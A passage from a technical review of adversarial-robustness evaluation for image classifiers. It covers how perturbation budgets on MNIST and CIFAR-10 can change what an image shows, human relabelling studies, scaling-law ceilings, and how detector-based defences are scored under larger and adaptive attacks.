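| Images | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The big jump for the handmade images probably occurs because the old and new strokes have so little contrast at ε = 0.4. The editor can fade an unwanted white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which a person sees as two similar greys. At ε = 0.3, the old stroke can fade only to 0.7 and the new one can reach only 0.3. A classifier that rounds pixels would still recover the original digit at either budget, because the old stroke stays above 0.5 and the new one below it. Rounding makes a classifier robust to large changes on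 MNIST, but it can also make the classifier ignore a digit that people can see.

### How robust models did against the new labels

Tramèr and colleagues tested several models on the automatically generated images that people had relabelled. The undefended network matched the new labels on 33% of images at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at 0.3, matched the new labels on none of the images at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues don't count the 0.4 images as attacks on that network because they lie outside its stated budget. At 0.4, another defence, Binary-ABS, had a reported robust accuracy of 60% and matched the new labels on 8% of images.

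These percentages come from few images, about 21 at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so small differences between models mean little. The overall pattern is clearer. Among networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even a network trained at a budget below 0.1 did worse on this test than an undefended one.

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within ε alters the model's answer on certain images. For one such model, the proof guarantees at least 87% robust accuracy on the MNIST test set at ε = 0.4.

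| Images at ε = 0.4 | Model agrees with the original label | Model agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automated | 96% | 63% |
| 50 by hand | | 12% |

The proof is correct, and it makes these failures unavoidable. If the model must answer "3" to everything within 0.4 of a certain image, and one of those inputs is a clear 5, the model must get the 5 wrong. The agreement figures are what one would expect from a model that always repeats the original label, because people relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, leaving 63% and 12% with their original labels.

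Such a model can still do well on ordinary test digits by relying on patterns that predict the class in MNIST but not in handwriting generally. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the training and test sets may contain nothing like the handmade images. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example of such a pattern. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 barely affect it, but people don't define an 8 by it. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robustness at large budgets harder to learn and brought the models closer to human labels, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

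### Why no single ε fits every digit

A smaller budget would reduce the problem without removing it, because l∞ size doesn't measure how distorted an image looks to people. Sharma and Chen attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues with EAD, a method that keeps the l1 and l2 sizes of the change small but doesn't limit its l∞ size. In one setting, its successful images had an average l∞ change of 0.8, yet they looked much less distorted than PGD images with a similar l∞ size, because EAD changes a few pixels a lot while PGD adds noise everywhere. The total l1 change averaged about 19 for EAD and 270 for PGD at 0.8, although PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images and EAD on only 39.9%.

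So a change of 0.8 can leave a digit readable, while a carefully placed change of 0.4 can turn it into another digit. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different class. A model robust only to changes smaller than ε*(x) may still fail on larger ones that leave the digit intact, but a model robust to changes larger than ε*(x) must get at least one altered image wrong. They also prove that finding a distance measure that avoids this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task.

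### What accuracy at these budgets measures

At 0.5 and above, a classifier that ignores its input can get the best possible score, 11.35%, so robust accuracy can't be used to tell whether one defence classifies digits better than another. These budgets can still be used to test the attack, because a reported score well above 11.35% means that the attack was too weak or the scoring was wrong.

The error that Fort found in the attack on the ensemble defence would invalidate a test on MNIST much sooner than one on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.3, the limit would reach 0.6 in the second round, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square.

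At 0.4, even a genuine high score doesn't mean that the model is right, because the score measures how consistently the model keeps its original answer. By this measure, a model that misses a newly drawn digit is far more robust than a person who reads it correctly. If only the original labels counted as correct, the people in the labelling study would score at most about 12% on the handmade images, while the certified model is guaranteed at least 87% on the full test set.

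The usual budget of 0.3 can also be too large. People gave a new label to 26% of the handmade images, so they would score at most about 74%, with a margin of error of about 12 points because there were only 50 images. Mądry and colleagues measured 89.3% for their network at 0.3 under their more thorough PGD test. Some of that score may come from keeping the original answer on digits that an attacker could redraw as other digits. Comparing models at 0.3 still gives some information about their resistance to ordinary adversarial noise, but scores close to 100% aren't a sensible goal.

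An ε of 0.3 also doesn't carry over from MNIST to other datasets, even those with the same image size and pixel scale. *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (Wen, Rios and Itti, 2020) used 0.3 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of small colour photographs. The paper acknowledges that this much noise makes Fashion-MNIST pictures hard even for people to classify, and suggests 0.15 or less for a good attack. Shades of grey matter in pictures of clothing, so an attacker can hide what a picture shows without closing the gap between black and white.

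## CIFAR-10 at 8/255: images that people also misread

On MNIST, an attacker can redraw a digit within the usual budget, so a model that keeps its original answer may be wrong. A similar problem occurs on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, even though a change of eight colour levels is often hard to see. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that people also misread many of the images that fool one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models. The paper counts 727 of these images as invalid, meaning that the original class was no longer perceptible. Removing them from the test would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the score would then depend on human judgement, and researchers disagree about whether that is worth it.

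### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 71% when ordinary classifiers get nearly every clean image right. Perhaps the models and datasets were simply too small. To find out, they adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. One of them has this form:

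L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

For perfect synthetic images, the fitted value of E is 0.48. The researchers convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, also fitted to their results:

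accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The predicted ceiling is 89.8%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.48, but the exact figure depends on the formula and the data. A second scaling law leaves a loss of 0.52, or about 87% on the same line. The first formula leaves a loss of 0.56, or about 84%, with images as good as those from one of the best available generators. All three accuracies are for 40 steps of PGD, and they tend to be about one point higher than accuracies under AutoAttack.

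The team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best model. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The paper concludes that perfect robustness is impossible, but curves fitted to one family of networks and one way of training aren't enough to establish this.

The formulas were more immediately useful for choosing a model size, as they indicated that the previous best model was too large for its training data. The team trained a network with 366 million parameters on about 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. This was the top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench when Fort and Lakshminarayanan published their ensemble defence.

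### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 images

The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about 632 without an attack, so the attack caused about 2,000 of the errors.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions of all 2,629 images to three members of the research team and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The three people worked through batches of 100 at home or in the office over several days. For each attacked image, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the clean version afterwards, which GPT-4 did not.

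| | Correct on the 2,629 attacked images | Estimated accuracy on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three people | about 1,675 (63.7%) | 90.46% |
| GPT-4 | 1,160 (44.1%) | 85.31% |

The last column assumes that people and GPT-4 would label the other 7,371 images correctly, which the team did not test. The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling of 89.8%, and the researchers treat this as support for both figures. The agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly luck, since the second scaling law gives a ceiling about three points lower. The attack was also designed to fool the model, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the human estimate doesn't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

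People were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. This implies they misread more than a tenth of the images before any attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to identify even when clean.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants (counting GPT-4) gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. An image was invalid if only GPT-4 got it right, or if only one person did and had low confidence, because a single correct answer might be a lucky guess. The rule can't remove luck entirely. If all four participants picked from the ten classes at random, at least two would be right about 5% of the time.

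The model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer on 39% of the invalid images, or about 284. The researchers call these images deceptive. In one, a horse has come to look like a dog. They call the rest ambiguous, because no object is clearly visible.

Three people are too few to estimate how many images the general public would misread, and these three knew what the study was about. The team has put some of the images in an online quiz so others can check the judgements. The rule also leaves out the participants' answers on the clean versions, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack.

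### What removing the images does to the score

The effect on the score is a matter of arithmetic:

| Treatment of the 727 images | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors (the usual rule) | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove them | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count them as correct | 8,098 / 10,000 | 80.98% |

The second row shows the revised benchmark that Bartoldson and colleagues propose, and their published figure is also 79.49%. The model's score rises because the test now has fewer images, not because the model classifies more of them correctly. The team estimates average human accuracy on the same 9,273 images at 96.46%.

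This calculation removes invalid images only from the model's errors, because the participants inspected only those. AutoAttack also tried altered versions of the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, and some of those versions may show a different class too, like the redrawn MNIST digits. If 5% of the 7,371 were invalid, removing them as well would give 7,002 / 8,904, or 78.6%. If invalid images were as common among the 7,371 as among the errors (27.7%), the score would return to 73.71%. They are probably less common, since an image that has come to resemble another class is more likely to fool the model, but someone would have to inspect the images to confirm this.

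Removing the 727 images also favours the model whose errors were used to compile the list. That model got all of them wrong, so it loses no correct answers. Suppose a second model also classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 images correctly, but 200 of those are on the list. Its revised score is 7,171 / 9,273, or 77.3%. The two models were tied before and are now more than two points apart, only because the list came from the first model's errors. A fair comparison would need people to inspect the attacked images for both models.

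### Two images shown to a lecture audience

Fort makes a similar objection to the tests of the ensemble defence. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled a strong version of the defence with changes of no more than 8/255. The model had labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the model. Fort argues that benchmarks should not automatically count such cases as failures, because the attack may have changed what the picture shows.

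The demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often. Fort chose both images and doesn't report the size of the audience or the number of votes. The short list of options probably also affected the answers. People who see only a vague grey shape may pick "road" because it fits better than the other options, and might have answered differently if they could choose from all 100 CIFAR-100 classes.

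Zhang and colleagues looked at the images from their corrected attack. Some changes were easy to interpret, such as a cat that had taken on features of a dog, while others did not seem to resemble anything. They had no outside participants either, and they attacked a simpler version of the defence, so the two accounts are compatible. They also point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had interpretable perturbations but little robustness. Whether an attack looks meaningful is therefore a poor guide to the model's robustness.

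Excluding invalid images would not restore the defence's originally claimed accuracy. The corrected attack left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fooling the model on about 89 of the 100 test images. If people rejected those images at the rate in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, robust accuracy would rise to about 14.5%. To return to the 62% measured before the corrected attack, people would have to reject about 82 of the 89.

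A much larger experiment gives reason to doubt that robust models generally classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the classifiers would label it differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

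Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average has to be about 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of two classifiers, but any one of the four could have matched people far more often than the others. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so the pictures were not simply unclear. Seventeen other robust models, which played no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often.

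The pictures came from a generator and were not small changes to photographs, so they don't show how people would label attacked images at 8/255. They do show that a model can be robust within its budget and still place the boundary between classes differently than people do. So if a model and an audience make the same mistake on a few images, that is only weak evidence that they classify images the same way.

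### Training when the class may change

The problem also affects adversarial training, which rewards a model for keeping the original label even when the altered image shows something else. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, give the example of a frog image that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255. The training label is still "frog", so the model learns to ignore features it needs to recognise deer.

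Raising the budget of ordinary PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%, but increased accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient attack, from 15.77% to 26.73%.

Their method begins by dividing the allowed inputs into two sets. O(x) is again the class that a person sees in an image x, and x̂ is any image within the budget:

Oracle-Invariant: O(x̂) = O(x)

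Oracle-Sensitive: O(x̂) ≠ O(x)

The "oracle" is the person. These sets depend only on the image and the budget, whereas the two kinds of adversarial example in the MNIST study depend on the model's prediction. Ideally, a model's prediction would stay the same throughout the Oracle-Invariant set and change with the person's label in the Oracle-Sensitive set. Addepalli and colleagues set no requirement for images that a person couldn't label.

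People can't label every attacked image during training, because each pass through the data creates new ones. Instead, the researchers train more or less as usual up to 12/255, assuming that changes of this size don't alter the class. From 12/255 to 16/255, they alternate between two kinds of attack.

One attack tries to fool the model while keeping the image similar to the original. It maximises

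L(x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

where LPIPS is a measure of how different two images look, based on a neural network's internal features, and λ sets how much this difference counts. The model learns to give the same answer to the result as to the clean image.

The other attack has no such penalty, so its images may show a new class. It finds a perturbation δ̂ at a budget of 16/255 or more and clips it to the current training budget. The model then learns to match a mixture of two of its own outputs:

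α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂)

Suppose the model gives the clean image a 90% probability of being a frog and 10% of being a deer, and the strongly altered image 30% and 70%. With α = 0.5, the target is 60% frog and 40% deer. Ordinary adversarial training would push the model towards 100% frog.

The table compares this method with AWP, the leading earlier method that used no extra training data.

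| Data and network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | New method | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | New method | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |
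| CIFAR-100, larger network | AWP | 62.73% | 29.59% | 14.96% | 11.04% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | New method | 65.73% | 30.35% | 17.15% | 12.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the new method improves robust accuracy at both budgets with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises too.

At 16/255, the researchers mainly rely on two gradient-free attacks because these rarely make an image look like another class. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, accuracy is 35.31% under these two attacks and 26.57% under AutoAttack. The gap may include both images whose class has changed and valid adversarial examples that the gradient-free attacks missed, but the share of each can't be determined without human labels.

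The same uncertainty affects the comparison with ordinary training. On the smaller network, the new method scores 22.73% under GAMA-PGD at 16/255, four points below ordinary PGD training. Ordinary training would therefore rank higher at a fixed budget of 16/255, despite its 15-point loss in clean accuracy. If many of the images that account for the four-point gap were frogs that now look like deer, the lower score would be the better result. But this is a guess, because the study had no human participants to check what the images look like.

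The researchers looked at individual images and noticed that low-contrast ones changed class at smaller budgets, while high-contrast ones often kept their class at 16/255 and even 32/255. The new method's advantage over AWP was also larger on high-contrast images, as one would expect if it mainly improves robustness to changes that preserve the class.

Addepalli and colleagues assumed that no change of 8/255 alters the class of a CIFAR-10 image, but the later human study contradicts this. The assumption may have been more accurate for 2022 models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks are more likely to fool people when the attacked network is robust, so invalid images may become more common as models become more robust. The method also substitutes the model's own prediction for a person's judgement, which is harder to defend given the results of Reznik and colleagues.

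### Noticing a change and misreading the class

Other recent studies test whether people can tell that an image has been altered. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds. Each person saw ten birds in five versions, one clean and four altered with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and said whether each image had been altered. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes but spotted over 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

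*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower figures, with participants flagging only 27.4% of attacked images at a budget of eight colour levels and 42% at sixteen. That study used different pictures and a different attack. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had also seen an example at 8/255 before they started, and saw several versions of the same bird.

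The type of attack can matter as much as the budget. In a second test, ten participants viewed images from attacks that all had a budget of sixteen levels. They picked out 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

A person may see nothing odd in one of the deceptive images from the CIFAR-10 study and still give the wrong class, so none of these figures can replace a test of whether the class has changed.

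### Excluding images or keeping a fixed budget

Bartoldson and colleagues want a benchmark to show how close a model comes to human performance. On the current benchmark, a model that classified every attacked image as an average person does would still lose about ten points, and its developers might spend years trying to remove errors that people make too. The team recommends removing invalid images and designing attacks that produce only valid ones. Such an attack would need an automatic way to tell whether an image's class has changed, which is difficult for much the same reason as finding a better distance measure on MNIST.

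Most researchers keep the fixed budget, often just because earlier work used it. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most datasets to match previous studies. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much clean accuracy robust models give up, uses the same budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The convention makes sense partly because anyone can run a script to check that a change is no larger than 8/255 and get the same answer, while two groups of people may disagree about a blurry photograph. If people judged the images, evaluators would also have to agree on a rule for which ones to count. In the MNIST study, a digit counted as changed only if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. Bartoldson and colleagues keep an image if one person confidently gives the original label, and reject it if everyone is merely confused. The two rules could give quite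 different scores for the same images. A fixed budget also prevents developers from dismissing their model's failures as ambiguous after seeing them.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a single test. Reznik and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, each with 168 images that counted towards the results. At that rate, having ten people label each of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 errors would take about 157 sessions and cost $630, although choosing among ten classes would take longer than choosing between two. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a standard procedure for testing whether people can tell altered images from authentic ones, with reusable code and more than 30,000 ratings. It covers attacks with no norm limit and doesn't test whether people can identify an image's class, but it shows that human testing can be made repeatable. The greater difficulty is that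 every new model or attack produces new images that people would have to label.

Evaluators can avoid some invalid images by choosing a smaller budget in advance. *SORA* lowered ε to 3/255 for a dataset of grey-scale tissue images, out of concern that larger changes might alter the true labels. This keeps the test reproducible without requiring anyone to judge individual images, but one budget per dataset can't suit both high-contrast and low-contrast images.

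The choice matters most near the top of the rankings. Removing the 727 images raises the leading model's score by 5.8 points, more than twice its lead over the previous best model, which scored 71.07%. The two models might stay in the same order, because attacks on the older model probably produce invalid images too. But the participants inspected the errors of only one model, so their judgements can't show whether the lead would grow, shrink or disappear.

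## Detectors: when a stronger attack makes a defence look better

Some defences include a detector, which lets the system refuse to classify suspicious inputs. An ordinary classifier's accuracy falls as the attack's budget grows, but a classifier with a detector can score higher against a larger attack because larger changes are often easier to flag. An evaluator who tests such a defence only at a very large budget may therefore overstate its robustness.

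### How a detector decides what to reject

Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixel values, most of which look like noise. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) explain in *FADER* that many detectors rely on the assumption that adversarial examples lie outside this part. These detectors compare each input with the training data, often using the outputs of the network's layers instead of the pixels. The further an input lies from the training examples of a class, the lower its score for that class. If no class scores high enough, the system rejects the input.

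Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, proposed a defence of this kind. They train a separate classifier on the output of each of three layers, and another classifier combines the results into one score per class, s₁ to s_c. The system accepts an image only if

max(s₁, …, s_c) > θ

where θ is the rejection threshold. With θ = 0.5, the system accepts an image whose highest score is 0.9 for "dog" and rejects one whose highest score is 0.4. Raising θ catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary photographs.

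### Scoring the classifier and detector together

An attack gets past the whole system only if the classifier gives a wrong answer and the detector doesn't flag the image. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, therefore define robust accuracy for the system as

1 − (share of attacked images that are misclassified and not flagged)

This score isn't enough by itself, because a detector that flags everything would get 100%. The evaluator also has to report accuracy on clean images, where the system succeeds only if the classifier is right and the detector raises no false alarm. Yun and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with their detector against PGD at 8/255:

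| Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy of the system | Robust accuracy of the system |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.49% | 0.00% |
| 5% | 88.70% | 99.27% |
| 25% | 71.71% | 99.92% |
| 50% | 48.70% | 99.95% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 50% adds less than a point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 40 points. Even at the 5% setting, the detector raises overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 3.7% of inputs, although a missed attack may do more harm than a false alarm. If 1% of all inputs were PGD attacks, the system would handle 88.8% of inputs correctly, compared with 91.6% for the classifier alone.

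Researchers often summarise a detector with AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve shows the share of attacked inputs flagged against the share of clean inputs flagged, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a random attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one:

AUC = P( score of attacked input > score of clean input )

Suppose three clean images score 1, 2 and 5, and three attacked images score 3, 4 and 6. The attacked image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 78%. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores would give 50% on average.

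AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But it leaves out the classifier's answers, so it can't show how many wrong answers get through. It also covers thresholds that few people would use, such as one that rejects half of all clean images.

### Detection scores from ε = 0.01 to 0.10

Yun and colleagues' detector combines two tests. Recovery testing (RT) uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last hidden layer. An image is suspicious if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. Logit-layer testing (LT) slightly transforms the image, then compares the change in the classifier's output with the change in the intermediate layers. LT gives more weight to images on which the classifier is unsure.

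The combined score, RLT, rescales both results so that clean images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each, then adds their squares:

RLT = (rescaled RT)² + (rescaled LT)²

The researchers measured the AUC of all three scores on CIFAR-10 at ten l∞ budgets, from 0.01 to 0.10 (about 2.5/255 to 25.5/255). They used PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

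RT's AUC generally rose with the budget, while LT's often fell. RLT's also generally rose, and it varied more smoothly than the other two. The details depended on the attack. The paper gives these results only as curves, and the detectors had a shortened training run. An earlier version of the paper said the sweep showed consistent improvement, which overlooks the decline in LT's AUC.

LT's decline probably has to do with the weight it gives to uncertainty, measured by entropy. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 55% and 45%, the entropy is 0.69. At 99.9% and 0.1%, it is only 0.008. A stronger attack often makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class, so LT can give the image a low score. RLT may hold up better because it squares the rescaled RT and LT scores before adding them, so an unusually low LT score also raises the RLT score. An image with rescaled scores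 of 2.5 on RT and −1 on LT gets 7.25, compared with an average of 2 for clean images.

The choice of budget also affects the paper's main comparison of detectors. In that comparison, Yun and colleagues ran FGSM at 0.05 (about 13/255) to match earlier work, and RLT had an AUC of 99.85%. At 8/255, with a 5% false-alarm rate, RLT flagged only 84.84% of FGSM images.

The paper's AutoAttack results for RLT need some caution. It reports an AUC of 99.99%, but in another test at 8/255, RLT missed 6.13% of AutoAttack images even with a threshold that flagged half of the clean ones. Those rates limit the AUC to at most 96.9%, so either the two results come from different set-ups or one of them is wrong.

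### Why larger changes are easier to flag

PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier gives a wrong answer, for as long as its steps and budget allow. This can push the image far past the decision boundary and far from any training data. Suppose an image's internal representation has to move 4 units to change the classifier's answer, and the detector flags it after it moves 10. An attack that moves it 6 units succeeds undetected. With a larger budget, the same attack might move it 12 units and trigger the detector.

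A detector can flag an image just because the change to it is large. Yun and colleagues set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images and tested it on images with random noise that didn't change the classifier's answer. It flagged 4.46% of these images when the noise was up to 8/255, but 17.51% at 32/255. At 8/255, the usual budget, it flagged 99.27% of images attacked with PGD, so there it was responding to something other than the size of the change.

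Other detectors also tend to do better against larger changes. In *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021), the average AUC against FGSM rises from 0.930 at ε = 0.05 to 0.981 at 0.3, and against PGD from 0.972 to 0.996. The detection accuracy of one method in *MixDefense* (2021) rises steeply with the size of the change, then levels off above 97%.

Some researchers choose smaller budgets for this reason. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested EPS-AD, a recent detector, on unfamiliar attacks. The detector's average AUC was 0.94 at both 8/255 and 16/255 but notably lower at 4/255, so the paper uses 4/255 as its main budget. Wen and colleagues suggested a limit of 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST partly because most defence programs fail to detect changes that small.

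The detector BEYOND is an exception. According to the earlier version of Yun and colleagues' paper, it tends to get worse at larger budgets because it relies on the network's final features being stable.

### An example with 100 images

Suppose an evaluator attacks the same 100 images at two budgets, using an attack that isn't designed to evade the detector. The detector's threshold is the same both times, so its false-alarm rate on clean images doesn't change.

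| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 60 | 95 |
| Flagged | 40 | 92 |
| Both misclassified and flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Misclassified but not flagged | 30 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy of the classifier alone | 40% | 5% |
| Robust accuracy of the system | 70% | 95% |

At the larger budget, the attack fools the classifier 35 more times, but 25 fewer errors go undetected. An evaluator who tested only at the larger budget would report 95% robust accuracy and might conclude that the system is even safer at smaller budgets.

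But the system's true robust accuracy at the larger budget is at most 70%, not 95%. Every adversarial image from the first attack also lies within the larger budget, so an attacker could submit the same 30 that got through before. If the five undetected errors from the second attack came from other original images, true robust accuracy is at most 65%.

For a system with fixed answers, true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget only adds options for the attacker. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed failures that a smaller change would have caused. The evaluator can correct for this by counting an image as a failure at ε if any attack within ε succeeds on it.

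### Attacks that also target the detector

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, treat attacks that ignore the detector as a kind of transfer attack. Such attacks search only for images that fool the classifier, and those images may not get past the full defence. An adaptive attack has to balance causing a wrong answer against keeping the detector's suspicion score low.

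These aims often conflict. Yun and colleagues found that on 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD images, the direction that most increased the classifier's error pointed at least partly against the one that most reduced the RT score. A larger budget can leave more room to satisfy both aims.

With an adaptive attack, robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, as it does for an ordinary classifier. At 5% false alarms, Yun and colleagues report these results for the whole system:

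| Detector | ε = 0.01 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.40% | 33.70% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 0.00% |

At 8/255 and the same false-alarm rate, RLT had scored 99.27% against ordinary PGD. A second adaptive attack reduced its score further, to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on how the attack weighted the two aims. The adaptive tests include only images that the classifier got right before the attack, but this difference in scoring is too small to explain a drop of more than 65 points.

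RLT did much better with an adversarially trained classifier, scoring over 93% against the second adaptive attack. This can't be compared directly with the 73.71% for the leading CIFAR-10 model in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, because the RLT figure counts flagged images as successes and leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain to be tried.

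### Accuracy curves for Deep Neural Rejection

Sotgiu and colleagues tested their defence with an attack that accounted for rejection, and plotted accuracy against the l2 budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They averaged the results over five runs with 1,000 test images each, and set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images.

Rejections count as errors on clean images, but on attacked images they count as successes, as correct classifications do. This can make the accuracy curve jump upward just after ε = 0. Suppose the system accepts and correctly classifies 88 of 100 clean images, rejects 10 and misclassifies 2. Its clean accuracy is 88%. After a change too small to affect any of these outcomes, its robust accuracy is 98%, because the 10 rejections now count as successes. Comparing the rest of the curve with its value at ε = 0 can therefore be misleading.

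The rejection rate rose with ε at first because small alterations moved images away from the training data. At larger budgets the detector began to miss altered images, because the attack could move an image all the way across the gap between classes, until its representation looked like that of an ordinary training image from another class.

Subtracting the rejection rate from accuracy gives the share of attacked images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. With 80% accuracy and 50% rejection, that share is 30%. Sotgiu and colleagues compared their defence with an older one that uses only the last layer. The older defence rejected more images at some budgets but was less accurate, because it made more mistakes on the images it accepted. A high rejection rate alone therefore does not show that one defence is more robust than another.

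### Why every detector fails at a large enough budget

Sotgiu and colleagues argue that any defence's robust accuracy must fall to zero if the budget is large enough, because the attacker can replace the image with a genuine one from another class. A detector could reject that image only by also rejecting it when an honest user submits it. The attack therefore succeeds as long as the system accepts at least one image from another class.

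The uniform grey image that limits MNIST classifiers to 11.35% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.5 doesn't limit detectors in the same way, because a detector can flag it without rejecting any real digits, and the flag would count as a success. At a budget of 1.0, however, the attacker can submit any real digit.

If the curve stays above zero at very large budgets, the attack is probably too weak. Pintor and colleagues check for this automatically by running the attack on a small sample of images with no budget limit and reporting a problem if it fails on even one. Passing the check doesn't prove that the attack is strong at smaller budgets.

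The curve is most useful for showing where the defence fails. Sotgiu and colleagues consider a defence robust enough if only changes that might alter an image's true class can break it, and better than a rival if it breaks at a larger budget. Both judgements depend on how strong the attack is. Pintor and colleagues, several of whom helped create Deep Neural Rejection, later found flaws in its first evaluation, so its published curves may overstate the budget it can withstand.

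## Choosing budgets for a fair comparison between defences

Two defences can change places in a ranking when the evaluator changes the perturbation budget ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plotted accuracy against budget for eight CIFAR-10 models. Of the two strongest models, one had the higher accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.05 and the other at 0.15, so a test at a single ε would have missed the reversal. Evaluators also have to decide how much computation each attack gets, which can change a defence's score as much as ε does.

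### Two defences that change places

The two models are PGD-AT, which uses the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES, which uses a variant of it. TRADES trains the network to classify clean images correctly and, as a separate aim, to give each altered image an output similar to the clean image's. Both networks have the same architecture and a stated budget of 8/255. The attack in the table is BIM, which is PGD without the random start.

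| | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.3% | 84.9% |
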